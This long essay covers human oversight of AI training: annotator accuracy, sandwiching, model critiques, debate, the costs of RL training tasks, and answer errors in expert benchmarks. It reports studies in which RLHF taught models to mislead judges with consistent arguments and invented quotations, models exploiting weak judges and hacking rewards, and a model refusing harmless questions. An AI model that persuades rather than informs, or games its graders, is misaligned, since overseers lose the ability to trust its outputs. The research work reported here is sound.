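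According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the outsiders, well-educated people with a search engine, spent an average of more than 30 minutes per question and got 34% right. Guessing among the four options would get 25%. The specialists got 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes identified in retrospect. General annotators usually have less scientific training than these outsiders and much less time, so they would be unlikely to do better.

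The questions were not a representative sample of science, though, because the writers earned more for questions that outsiders got wrong. The results show that specialists can write such questions on request, but not how often ordinary chatbot requests are that hard. Developers also couldn't count on a vote among outsiders to help with the hardest questions. GPQA Diamond, the 198-question subset that developers usually report results on, contains only questions that both specialists answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong.

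GPQA is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of models. GPT-4 scored 39% on its Diamond subset when the benchmark came out, and in September 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model had outscored specialists with PhDs. A person without specialist training can now ask a model that answers such questions correctly more often than the specialists did, but still has to notice when the model is wrong.

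### Judges whom the model has learned to persuade

Training can make those errors harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired 35 people who were used to close reading, many of them teachers, writers and editors. Each had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. A model had already chosen an answer and written an argument for it. The researchers compared people's verdicts on the model's answers and arguments before and after it was trained by RLHF with a reward model that predicted how people would judge such arguments.

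After the training, the readers approved the model's answers more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The readers' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than tossing a coin to choose between the two possible answers. If five such readers voted independently, their majority would be right only about a third of the time. On questions that both versions of the model got wrong, the readers accepted the wrong answer 65.1% of the time, up from 41.0%. Training with a more general reward model, based on preferences from a public site where people compare chatbots, raised the readers' error rate less, from 40.8% to 48.2%.

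Training made the model better at arguing for an answer. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which readers noticed. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent, and the statistics and quotations it invented were more believable.

Wen and colleagues ran a second experiment on code, this time with judges who had relevant training: ten students of computer science or electronic engineering with experience in Python. They had ten minutes per program and could run it and write their own tests. In a pilot, such judges had written two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. After this training, the students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The trained model's programs were more tangled and harder to read, but wrong ones often passed every test the students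 thought of. Some knowledge of the field was therefore not enough to protect judges with little time from being misled. When the researchers rewarded the model for being correct instead, it misled people far less often, so the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The models were small even for 2024, with about seven billion parameters, and three minutes is too short to read several thousand words. People with more time might have caught the errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people more time. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers read an answer and argument by GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew that the model was right most of the time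 but not always. Its actual accuracy was 75%.

The freelancers reached 74% accuracy, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer unread. A second group also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answers. That group reached 73%. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

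An accuracy of 74% is a poor guide to how useful the judgements are for training. Because a quarter of the items here are wrong, a judge who accepts everything scores 75%, but a model can learn nothing from identical marks. The judgements' value for training depends on how often judges reject the wrong items while still accepting the rest.

### Sandwiching

If people struggle to judge alone, a developer can try giving them better help. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, proposed a way to test such help. Researchers pick a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less skilled group tries to get reliable work out of the model by any method it likes. The experts stay out until the end, when they check how well the others did. Cotra called this sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups. One of her examples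 was to have people who can't code train a model to program as well as one trained by expert engineers.

Researchers keep the experts away to rehearse a situation in which no expert is good enough to check the model. A method that passed the test would also let a developer replace most of its specialists with general annotators. Sceptics replied that businesses have faced this problem for centuries without solving it. For example, a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve but not the law, working with a lawyer who doesn't know the business, will usually produce a worse contract than an owner with legal training would. One critic gave 80% odds that nobody would find a general solution without a major conceptual advance.

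Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first experiment along these lines at Anthropic, described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. Some questions came from professional and university exams. Others were about short stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes. The researchers simplified Cotra's design by using existing answer keys in place of experts and not letting participants retrain the model. People with the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had without it.

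That was encouraging, but the experiment had only five participants per task, and the researchers excluded one from each group for doing too well without help. On the exam questions, the excluded participant scored 84% unaided, compared with 57% for the other four. The design needs people who know less than the model, so the exclusion makes sense, but it also shows how much the result depended on who took part.

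Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants did worse on the exam questions when they had talked with the assistant for more than one turn. This suggests that some of the success came from participants answering the questions they knew and believing the assistant on the rest. A person who follows this rule can beat both the assistant and their own unaided score without judging whether the assistant is right. The rule stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

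Recchia and colleagues then ran their own version with 192 people recruited online. Each person answered four questions, chosen so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three. Accuracy rose from about 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, still below the model's 75%. The half who had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers scored 73%, compared with 69% for the rest. That difference was too small to be conclusive, but on the questions the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments did clearly better.

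The transcripts give some idea of how laypeople catch wrong answers. In 72 conversations, the participant chose correctly even though the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant drew out contradictions or pieced together the truth from several questions. This kind of questioning requires persistence more than medical or legal knowledge, so good general annotators could learn it. But it works only on models that contradict themselves, and Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval makes a model's false arguments more consistent.

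### Critiques written by a model

A developer can have a model point out what may be wrong with an answer, so that the annotator doesn't have to think of the right questions alone. At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tried this on computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained a model, CriticGPT, to read a question and an answer, quote the parts of the answer that looked faulty and explain the problem. For training data, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell which critiques had found it, which is much easier than finding an unknown bug.

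Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where the code contained errors a language model had made by itself. CriticGPT also caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. Those reviewers were programmers with a median of five years' Python experience, and they spent around 50 minutes on each review. The researchers attributed the gap mainly to people writing shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, such as how a particular software library works.

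OpenAI also tested the critic outside code, on ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a second annotator read the answer together with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second annotator agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second annotators reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and some annotators may have lowered their ratings because the critique was persuasive. Even so, the first annotators had clearly missed problems that they or their colleagues could recognize when shown a critique.

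The critic also invented bugs much more often than people did. Longer critiques found more real bugs but contained more imaginary ones. When contractors deleted or edited comments in the model's critique, the result was about as thorough and had fewer false alarms. They had to tell real bugs from imaginary ones, and they could run the code to check. A layperson reading a critique of a reply about warfarin has no such test. McAleese and colleagues didn't measure whether a model trained on the improved judgements would write better code.

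### Debate between models

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 to address that difficulty. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose, so the judge would need to follow the argument but not know the subject. Most experiments compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer the researchers assign, which is wrong half the time.

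*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes three such studies from 2023 and 2024, in which judges were more accurate with a debate than with a consultant. When human judges erred with a consultant, it was often because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. But outperforming consultancy is a weak test, because the consultant is wrong half of the time. In some of these studies, the debaters could also quote from a text that the judge hadn't read. Without that advantage, judges were not consistently more accurate with a debate than when they answered the question directly.

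*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful recent test of who can judge. The researchers analysed 507 decisions by people without expertise in the subjects, ten little-known developments in science and technology such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules). They recruited judges so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

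Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the debate group. It did not really change in the group that talked to a single adviser (51.3% to 48.8%), although that group started higher and so had less room to improve. Debate therefore helped people abandon misconceptions, the sort of error that voting makes worse. But they were still wrong more than 40% of the time on questions with two options, too often for a developer to want to train a medical model on their judgements.

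Carro and colleagues also grouped the judges and took majority votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterwards, or 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more. These were the best human results in the study, but most of the improvement came from the debates. Individual judges in the same pool were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate, so an unweighted vote added only about one percentage point. Having judges discuss the question with each other added nothing.

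Using judges' own confidence to filter their verdicts looks more promising. Verdicts given with at least 75% confidence after the debate were right 74% of the time. A developer could keep those and send the rest to a specialist. But raising the threshold to 85% only improved accuracy to 75%, and only about 28% of verdicts met it. Specialists would have to handle all the others, and a quarter of the verdicts the developer kept would still be wrong.

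People have done better on other subjects. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges assessing disputed claims about COVID-19 reached 70.1% accuracy with debate. Background knowledge may explain some of the difference, since most adults had heard a good deal about COVID-19 by then and few have heard of mirror life.

None of these experiments used models trained to persuade their particular judges. Carro and colleagues' review of the field reports mixed results from training models to debate. One 2026 study found that it reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on a model's feedback. In another, models trained with a weaker model as judge got better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight methods in which debate had the highest success rate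 for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the model, but every method succeeded less often as the model grew stronger. Figures from 2024 or 2025 may therefore overstate what the same annotators could do with the same help today.

### Mistakes that anyone can see

People need no specialist training to recognize some model failures, because the evidence is in plain view. In November 2026, researchers at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of such failures inspired by social media posts in which people showed leading models failing at elementary tasks. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

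The team wrote new questions of this kind and kept those that at least one of five leading models failed at least once in four tries. A question also had to be easy to explain, solvable with common sense or ordinary perception, and embarrassing for a model to get wrong. Four people then tried each one without a calculator, a search engine or a chatbot, and the team kept only those that at least three solved. The final benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants.

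The five best models answer 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues are more interested in consistency, so they also measure how often a model would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each. The same five models average 85.8%. If a model were 97% accurate and its errors fell at random, it would answer correctly on all 16 attempts only about 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because the errors cluster on particular questions. An annotator who finds one of those questions gives the developer a fault that can be reproduced and studied.

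About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging which way an arrow pointed. Letting models reason for longer helped a lot with text and symbols but much less with images. People showed the opposite pattern on the original candidate questions, doing best on images and worst on mathematics, logic and language. A developer would therefore get more from general annotators by showing them images than by having them check logic puzzles.

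Other failures would be visible to anyone who read the whole reply. Some models gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle even though the question differed in a crucial detail. In 42 cases, mostly involving smaller models, the reply worked out the correct result step by step but then gave a different final answer. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to respond in 1.6% of its attempts, although the questions were harmless.

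Even here, one annotator per item is not enough. People got 90.8% of the original questions in the final set right, but this overstates their accuracy because the team had already removed the questions that people found hard. On all 315 candidates, they got 80.3% right. A reviewer attributed nearly all of these errors to the people rather than the questions. Many were slips, which a second or third opinion would usually correct. But one of the discarded questions asked about an event that had never happened, and three of the four people answered with the name of a real treaty, which a majority vote would have recorded as the correct answer.

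## The argument that progress now depends on full-time specialists

The leading models now make few mistakes that anyone could catch, such as miscounting coffee mugs. In the summer of 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil argued that further progress depends on specialists who build training tasks full-time. All three work at Mechanize, which sells RL environments for software engineering. According to Mechanize's website, AI labs use these environments for training, so the three stand to gain if developers accept their argument.

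### The case for specialists

Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025), in *Sweatshop data is over*, start from the claim that models have little left to learn from simple tasks. Developers used to hire people at a few dollars an hour to label data and write text in bulk, which was enough because early models still had to learn the basics. Current models have mastered those, they argue, and now fail at long tasks, such as managing a large software project or debugging an intricate system.

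Specialist tasks also become less useful as models improve. Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers created the tasks in Mercor's benchmark *APEX-Agents* (2026). The best model scored 24.0% in January 2026. By September, Mercor (2026) was reporting 68.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 on a revised version. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because the revision changed some tasks and the grading, but a developer that bought one set of expert tasks would soon need another.

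The authors also say that no simple script can score the work that remains. A program can check whether a server runs, but an infrastructure engineer also has to avoid single points of failure and foresee bottlenecks, and a lawyer has to argue well enough to win in court. METR's experiment supports this, since project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed the tests. Marking can still be automatic, with specialists designing the graders. Mechanize tells job applicants that its graders combine tests with a rubric that a model applies. Tests are reliable, but the prompt has to spell out every detail they depend on. A model's verdicts are more flexible but can vary between runs.

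The argument also assumes that the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it without being able to write it down. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on data companies, notes that the choices lawyers and financial analysts make rarely appear in full on public web pages. But if a lawyer can't put into words what makes a contract good, a rubric she writes won't capture it. Testing the rubric on repeated attempts may help. Brendan Foody of Mercor told Sequoia Capital that his company runs a model ten times on a task, scores the attempts with the rubric, then has software and human reviewers check the scores. A lawyer who sees a bad contract get a high score may be able to say what the rubric left out, even if she couldn't have said so beforehand.

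That process takes time, which is the best reason for the authors' claim that specialists need to stay with the work. They expect building tasks to require careful attention over months, and they doubt that even highly skilled contractors who work only occasionally can provide it.

Besiroglu and colleagues compare GPT-3 with AlphaGo Zero, Google's Go-playing program, to show how much data matters. AlphaGo Zero used more compute but could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays and translate because it had learned from text. The comparison shows that training data determines what a model can do. But hardly anyone who wrote GPT-3's training text meant it for training a model, so the comparison is weak evidence for paying specialists.

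### Should a task cost as much as the compute?

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, add a financial argument. They estimate what a developer spends when a model practises on one task. By their account, a single attempt at a demanding task already ran to about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in August 2025, and attempts were getting five times longer each year. They therefore assume 500,000 tokens per attempt and 64 attempts per task. For the price of compute they take the $15 per million output tokens that xAI charged for its model Grok 4, reasoning that a developer could have sold the compute at that price instead:

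500,000 tokens × 64 attempts × $15 per million tokens = $480 per task per run

If the developer uses each task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. The authors think spending only $100 to create such a task would make little sense, and compare it to putting cheap tires on a Ferrari. They predicted that AI labs would be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. Erdil and colleagues take their figure of 64 attempts from DeepSeek-R1, but the Nature version of that paper gives 16 for R1-Zero, which would lower the total to $600. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also thinks their compute price is too high. In a comment under his essay *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), he points out that companies mark up what they charge customers, which could easily account for a factor of three. He also expects developers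 to train on many smaller tasks with shorter attempts. He agrees with the direction of the argument but thinks it overstates spending on the average environment, perhaps by ten times or more.

If compute does cost $2,400 per task, that justifies buying better tasks, but it doesn't follow that a task should cost about the same as the compute. Suppose a developer can buy a task for $100 or a better one for $1,000. With compute included, the totals are $2,500 and $3,400, so the better task is worth buying if the model learns at least 36% more from it. If compute cost only $240 per task, the totals would be $340 and $1,240, and the model would have to learn more than three and a half times as much from the better task. How much better the tasks should be depends on what a model gains from each extra dollar spent on a task, which the authors don't measure.

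They assume instead that data and compute are complementary, so that having more of one makes the other more valuable. A simple formula with this property is

learning from a task = *k* × *d*^*a* × *c*^*b*

where *d* is the money spent on making the task, *c* is the money spent on compute, and *k*, *a* and *b* are constants. A developer gets the most for its money when *d*/*c* = *a*/*b*. If compute spending per task rises fivefold, spending on making tasks should too, as the authors predict. But the formula calls for equal spending only if *a* equals *b*. If *b* is ten times as large, the developer should pay $240 for a task that uses $2,400 of compute. The Ferrari comparison has the same gap, since good tires are worth having but cost a tiny fraction of the price of the car.

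Compute can also partly replace expert work. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* describes reinforcement learning as a way to trade compute for expertise, because a model can practise many times on a small amount of expert material. A developer short of pharmacists could let the model make more attempts at each task the pharmacists write. Extra attempts would help less and less, but as long as they helped at all, the developer could get by with fewer or cheaper tasks than strict complementarity would suggest.

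Greenblatt expects developers to spend about ten times as much on compute for reinforcement learning as on environments. He argues that buying more compute is an established industrial process, while nobody can scale up production of good environments as quickly.

### What developers were paying a year later

The best public evidence on prices from the first half of that year comes from Epoch AI's newsletter, for which Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI developers, apparently around the turn of 2026. Several said a task usually cost $200 to $2,000, and one founder said $20,000 was possible but rare. The sample is small and some interviewees sell environments, but a researcher at a newer AI developer confirmed the range.

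Foody gave more recent figures to Sequoia Capital, some time after June 2026. He gave $2,000 per task as an example of what a customer typically pays, and put the full range at $50 to $10,000. He explained that ten hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour costs $1,500, to which Mercor adds its margin.

The average price of a task is probably below $2,000. Foody said that some leading labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month, which at $2,000 each would cost $100 million. Two such customers would have paid more than Mercor's total revenue, which was running at about $2 billion a year, or $167 million a month. In China, according to 硅星人, records of people using software sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each, and data covering a complete piece of work sells for about 10,000 yuan, or roughly $1,500.

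Mechanize's own tasks cost more. A typical one takes an engineer about a week, and Mechanize's job advertisement, *AI Trainer / RL Task Designer*, offers $300,000 a year. That comes to about $6,000 in salary per task, before compute and overheads. The August 2025 prediction was therefore right about expensive tasks but too high for the typical task on the market.

Prices also depend on who else gets the data. Two founders told Barber and Denain that an exclusive contract costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. Selling a task to five developers for $500 each brings in as much as one exclusive sale for $2,500, so a low price per customer doesn't always mean the task was cheap to make.

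These figures give no sign that developers spend similar amounts on tasks and compute. According to Foody, training an open model on 1,800 APEX-Agents tasks used about $500,000 of compute, or roughly $280 per task. At $2,000 each, the tasks would have cost about seven times as much as the compute, although Mercor sells off-the-shelf sets like this to several customers and probably charges each less. At the largest companies, compute is the larger expense. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2026. These are different companies, and the $19 billion pays for much more than reinforcement learning, but the gap is large enough to make Greenblatt's ratio plausible.

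### Who can build a good task

The interviews support Besiroglu and colleagues on the value of specialist knowledge. One founder said that domain knowledge and skill at prompting matter more than machine-learning skill for creating tasks. But another founder said that managing experts and controlling quality was harder than finding them, and a researcher said it was hard to keep contractors motivated and to make sure they weren't just having a language model do the work.

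Finding the right experts may have become harder since. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice president at Mercor, told 硅星人 in late 2026 that building expert networks had become difficult. An engineer who writes good Python is no longer enough, because Mercor also needs to see how that person gets a customer-management system to work with other tools.

Task writers also need to know what models can't yet do, which a career in medicine or law doesn't teach. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a very heavy user of the coding tool Claude Code may be better at finding those limits than an AI researcher. Mechanize says its new engineers most often go wrong by underestimating current models, and it advises taking the first idea and making it ten times harder. A pharmacist who rarely uses chatbots might spend a day on a task about warfarin and ibuprofen that every leading model already solves. Someone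 who had watched models work through hospital records could tell her which errors they tend to make, and she could judge which of those would harm a patient.

Developers can supply some of this knowledge themselves. According to Lawfare, they run experiments to find what a model still can't do and then order more data to fill the gaps, and years of such orders have concentrated know-how in a few suppliers. This supports the claim that sustained attention matters, but a company can sustain that attention even as its individual experts come and go.

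The case for full-time employment is weaker. Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, equivalent to about 4,800 full-time jobs, but they came from a network of more than five million people, according to *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026). *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that experts' contracts typically last at least three months and can be part-time. Mechanize does employ its engineers, but each builds a task in about a week, and the job advertisement describes the post as entry-level. Entry-level hiring falls far short of the "world's finest talent" that Besiroglu and colleagues called for, although an engineer who builds a task every week soon has months of experience.

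Much of the remaining work is ordinary software engineering. At Mechanize, checking and repairing the grader takes longer than thinking of the task. In one failure the company describes, a model was told to push its work to the main branch of a repository. It made its own copy of the repository and pushed there, so the grader found nothing and gave it zero. Fixing this requires careful thought about how a model might read the instruction, but little knowledge of the field.

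In Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026), for example, researchers read records of a small open model's attempts before training it on expert-made tasks, and found faults in the workspace. One tool for handling presentations returned an empty result every time, even when it had worked. Repairing these faults and adding a few aids, such as a reminder when the model was running out of space, raised its average score from 22.74% to 28.69% without any training. A full pass through the training tasks in the unrepaired workspace would have raised the score by about as much. When announcing Mercor's purchase of a company that builds copies of office software, Foody said that the constraint had shifted to the environments themselves.

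Some developers do without outside specialists. Nathan Lambert, quoted in bayesiansapien (2026), reported in May 2026 that Chinese developers considered bought data relatively poor and often preferred to build environments in-house, and that their researchers spent a good deal of their own time on this. By November, 硅星人 was reporting that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had increased their outside purchases that year. It also said that buyers had started measuring how much each purchase improves a model, and that they blacklist suppliers whose data proves to be messy.

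### Neither impossible nor trivial

A realistic task with an accurate grader can still teach a model nothing. As the formula for DeepSeek-R1 showed, training compares attempts at the same task, so it needs some to score higher than others. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then

P(at least one success in *n* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, because the developer pays for every attempt and the model learns nothing if they all fail. At a success rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success is about 28% in 16 attempts, 73% in 64, and 92% in 128. At a success rate of 0.1%, even 64 attempts would all fail 94% of the time.

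Very easy tasks waste compute in the same way. If a model succeeds on 99% of attempts, slightly more than half of all sets of 64 attempts will have no failures. One interviewee would drop a task once the success rate reached about 70%. Attempts at such a task still have different outcomes, but the model can learn more from harder tasks.

A developer may keep some tasks that the model never solves, because they can become useful as the model improves. But a success rate of zero can also mean that the task is impossible, perhaps because a file is missing. One founder checks for this by having a second annotator solve the task without seeing the answer. The second annotator must also be able to do the work, so a hard pharmacy task may take two pharmacists, one to write it and another to show that it can be done.

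Grader errors are also more harmful when successes are rare. With one success in 64 attempts, DeepSeek's formula gives the successful attempt a weight of about +7.9 and each failure about −0.13, so the model learns a great deal from the success if it is genuine. But suppose the grader wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts. At a true success rate of 50%, only about 1% of the rewarded attempts are wrong. At a true success rate of 2%, about a third are, and training reinforces them just as strongly as the real successes. The interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. One reason it matters is that a slightly faulty grader does the most damage on hard tasks, which are the ones developers now want.

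Difficulty also depends on the model. The data company Surge AI found that a mid-sized open model earned any reward on only 16.8% of Surge's training tasks, with four attempts at each. For a smaller model, the figure was 2.4%. When Surge gave partial credit, scoring each attempt by the share of the rubric's criteria it met, the mid-sized model earned some reward on 82.7% of tasks. Partial credit lets a model learn from tasks it can't yet finish, but it can also reward work that, like the output in Epoch's trial, earns many of the points without being usable.

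### Other sources of tasks

Developers might need fewer specialists if skills learned in mathematics and code carried over to other fields, where tasks are harder to make and score. The clearest recent evidence shows transfer in the opposite direction, from office work to code. Surge AI trained an open model on 27 categories of office work, none involving software, and its score on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro rose by 5.8 percentage points. Surge compared the model's attempts from before and after training and concluded that it had become better at keeping track of its goal and checking its work. In one coding task, the model initially removed some functions without checking what still used them, but after training it searched for the remaining uses and updated them.

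The size of the gain is uncertain because Surge sells this kind of data and OpenAI's audit had found many broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Mercor's training on office and legal tasks also improved its models' scores on a benchmark of command-line work, while their scores on GPQA and another test of academic knowledge did not change beyond the margin of error. The training seems to transfer a way of working more than knowledge of a subject. That might be enough for a drug interaction that every textbook covers, because the model has already been trained on the textbooks and may only need the habit of checking the patient's records. Mathematics tasks may be poor training for such habits. One founder told Barber and Denain that they are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities.

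Companies with many users can also get training data from them. According to Kourabi and Patel, data from users let Cursor and Windsurf, which make coding tools, train competitive models of their own without the resources of a large lab. Their users are mostly programmers, so when someone accepts or rewrites a suggestion, the company gets a skilled judgement without hiring an expert. A patient who thanks a chatbot for its advice about ibuprofen doesn't provide that kind of judgement, because she can't tell whether the advice was safe. Even records of professionals at work seldom explain why an employee did something, as 硅星人 points out, and data companies still hire experts to supply the reasons.

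The third alternative is to have models build the tasks, which already works on a large scale for code. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automated process that started with about 450,000 proposed changes to open-source projects. A model wrote the installation instructions for each candidate, and the process kept only candidates with tests that failed before the change and passed after it, as in SWE-bench. That left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the proposed changes, but each took almost no expert labour. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

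Foody goes too far in arguing that people remain necessary "almost definitionally" because measuring what lies beyond a model's abilities takes something more capable than the model. SWE-smith, another process that Kourabi and Patel describe, has a model insert bugs into working code and keeps those that make an existing test fail. Because the location of each bug is known from the start, the model doesn't need to be able to find it, and neither did the contractors who planted bugs for CriticGPT. Foody himself makes exceptions for code, some cybersecurity work, and training a weaker model on tasks that a stronger one has written.

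His argument is stronger where there is no working original to break and no test to run. One model could remove a clause from a good contract and another could look for the gap, but someone would first have to know that the contract was good. Foody says that when a model writes criteria for its own mistakes, it gets perhaps half of them right, which is too unreliable for training. His company, Mercor, sells the human alternative, but it also uses models to help experts write tasks.

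In *Don't build an RL environment startup*, the blogger andersonbcdefg expects developers to drop the experts as they dropped the crowdworkers, because once models have a skill, they can produce unlimited cheap data for it. Greenblatt expects this change to be gradual, with models helping people build mediocre environments well before the models can build good ones alone. The change has already begun at Mechanize, where engineers write little code themselves and spend most of their time directing AI agents. The company expects to automate more of the process, but also expects tasks to become so complex that each will need a team of engineers.

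## Why questions written by experts still contain errors

When only a specialist can write a task, few other people can check it. The best-documented example of what can go wrong is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in January 2025. They organized it because leading models were already scoring above 90% on older academic tests. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in a Nature paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, that nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions contributed questions. Most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees.

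The public set has 2,500 questions. Mathematics makes up 41% of them, biology and medicine 11%, and chemistry 7%. About three-quarters need a short, exact answer, and the rest are multiple-choice. A second model grades each response by comparing the tested model's final answer with the reference answer. Its instructions forbid it to solve the problem itself or to argue for a different answer, so any error in the reference answer directly affects the score.

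### Collecting questions that models fail

Contributors submitted each question with an answer and a written solution. Before a human reviewer saw it, the question had to be tested on several of the strongest models of 2024, including GPT-4o and o1. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that might have been a lucky guess. The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

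This filter can raise the share of wrong answers, because a model "fails" whenever its answer differs from the contributor's, even if the contributor is wrong. Suppose that 3% of the 70,000 submissions had a wrong reference answer, and that no model made the same mistake. All 2,100 would pass and make up 16% of the 13,000. If 5% were wrong, the share would be 27%. The real figures must be different, because people could try several versions of one question and models share some misconceptions with experts.

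The filter also favoured obscure questions. When a model reached the right answer by bad reasoning, the organizers encouraged the contributor to change the question, such as by changing the number of answer options. If the models kept answering a question correctly, its contributor could make it deeper, but making it more obscure or less clear might work just as well. The organizers explicitly allowed trivia and local customs. One of their published examples is about how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Critics later singled out a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The recorded answer is oganesson, so a chemist who answered radon would have been marked wrong. But physicists have only ever made five atoms of oganesson, it is probably a solid, and studies of the Earth's noble gases from that year don't count it.

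The organizers offered $500,000 in prizes: $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Everyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. So most contributors were working for authorship. They had some reason to be careful, since their names were attached to their questions, but a wrong answer would hurt them only if somebody noticed it.

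The reviewers were unlikely to notice these errors. They had graduate degrees in the relevant fields, and each question received one to three reviews in the first round. But according to the reviewer instructions in an earlier version of the paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), they were to spend three to five minutes on each question. They didn't have to check an answer if that would take more than five minutes, and they could give a score of "Unsure". Their main job was to see whether the question followed the guidelines. In five minutes, a pharmacist can tell that a question about storing a drug is precise and has a short answer, but she may not have time to find the standard and read its exceptions.

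The organizers acknowledged this limitation and, after the release, invited the public to report errors. Before the release, they had also audited a sample of the questions by having students from leading US universities solve them fully. Students, authors and organizers discussed each apparent error until they agreed. The organizers then removed or revised questions with similar faults and audited a second sample, which gave a final estimate of 15.4% for what they call expert disagreement. Each sample had 200 or 300 questions, depending on the version of the paper, so the estimate could be off by four or five percentage points in either direction.

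### What later audits found

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, concluded that a much higher share, 29 ± 3.7%, of HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed literature. It had noticed answers that looked wrong while testing an agent on HLE questions in these fields. As The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes, FutureHouse then used AI tools to search for published evidence, and biologists and chemists evaluated the answers together with the contributors' reasoning.

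One disputed question is how long a single-dose ampule remains usable after it is opened in a sterile environment. The recorded answer is one hour, based on the US standard for preparing sterile medicines. FutureHouse found that the standard's one-hour limit seems to apply only to single-dose vials. An ampule is a glass container that can't be resealed, and its contents have to be used immediately. An independent expert agreed. FutureHouse also found a slide on the California pharmacy board's website that could mislead a reader into answering one hour, and noted that AI research tools often make this mistake. The contributor may have been misled in the same way. A search tool can find the slide as easily as the standard, so it helps to have a specialist read the results.

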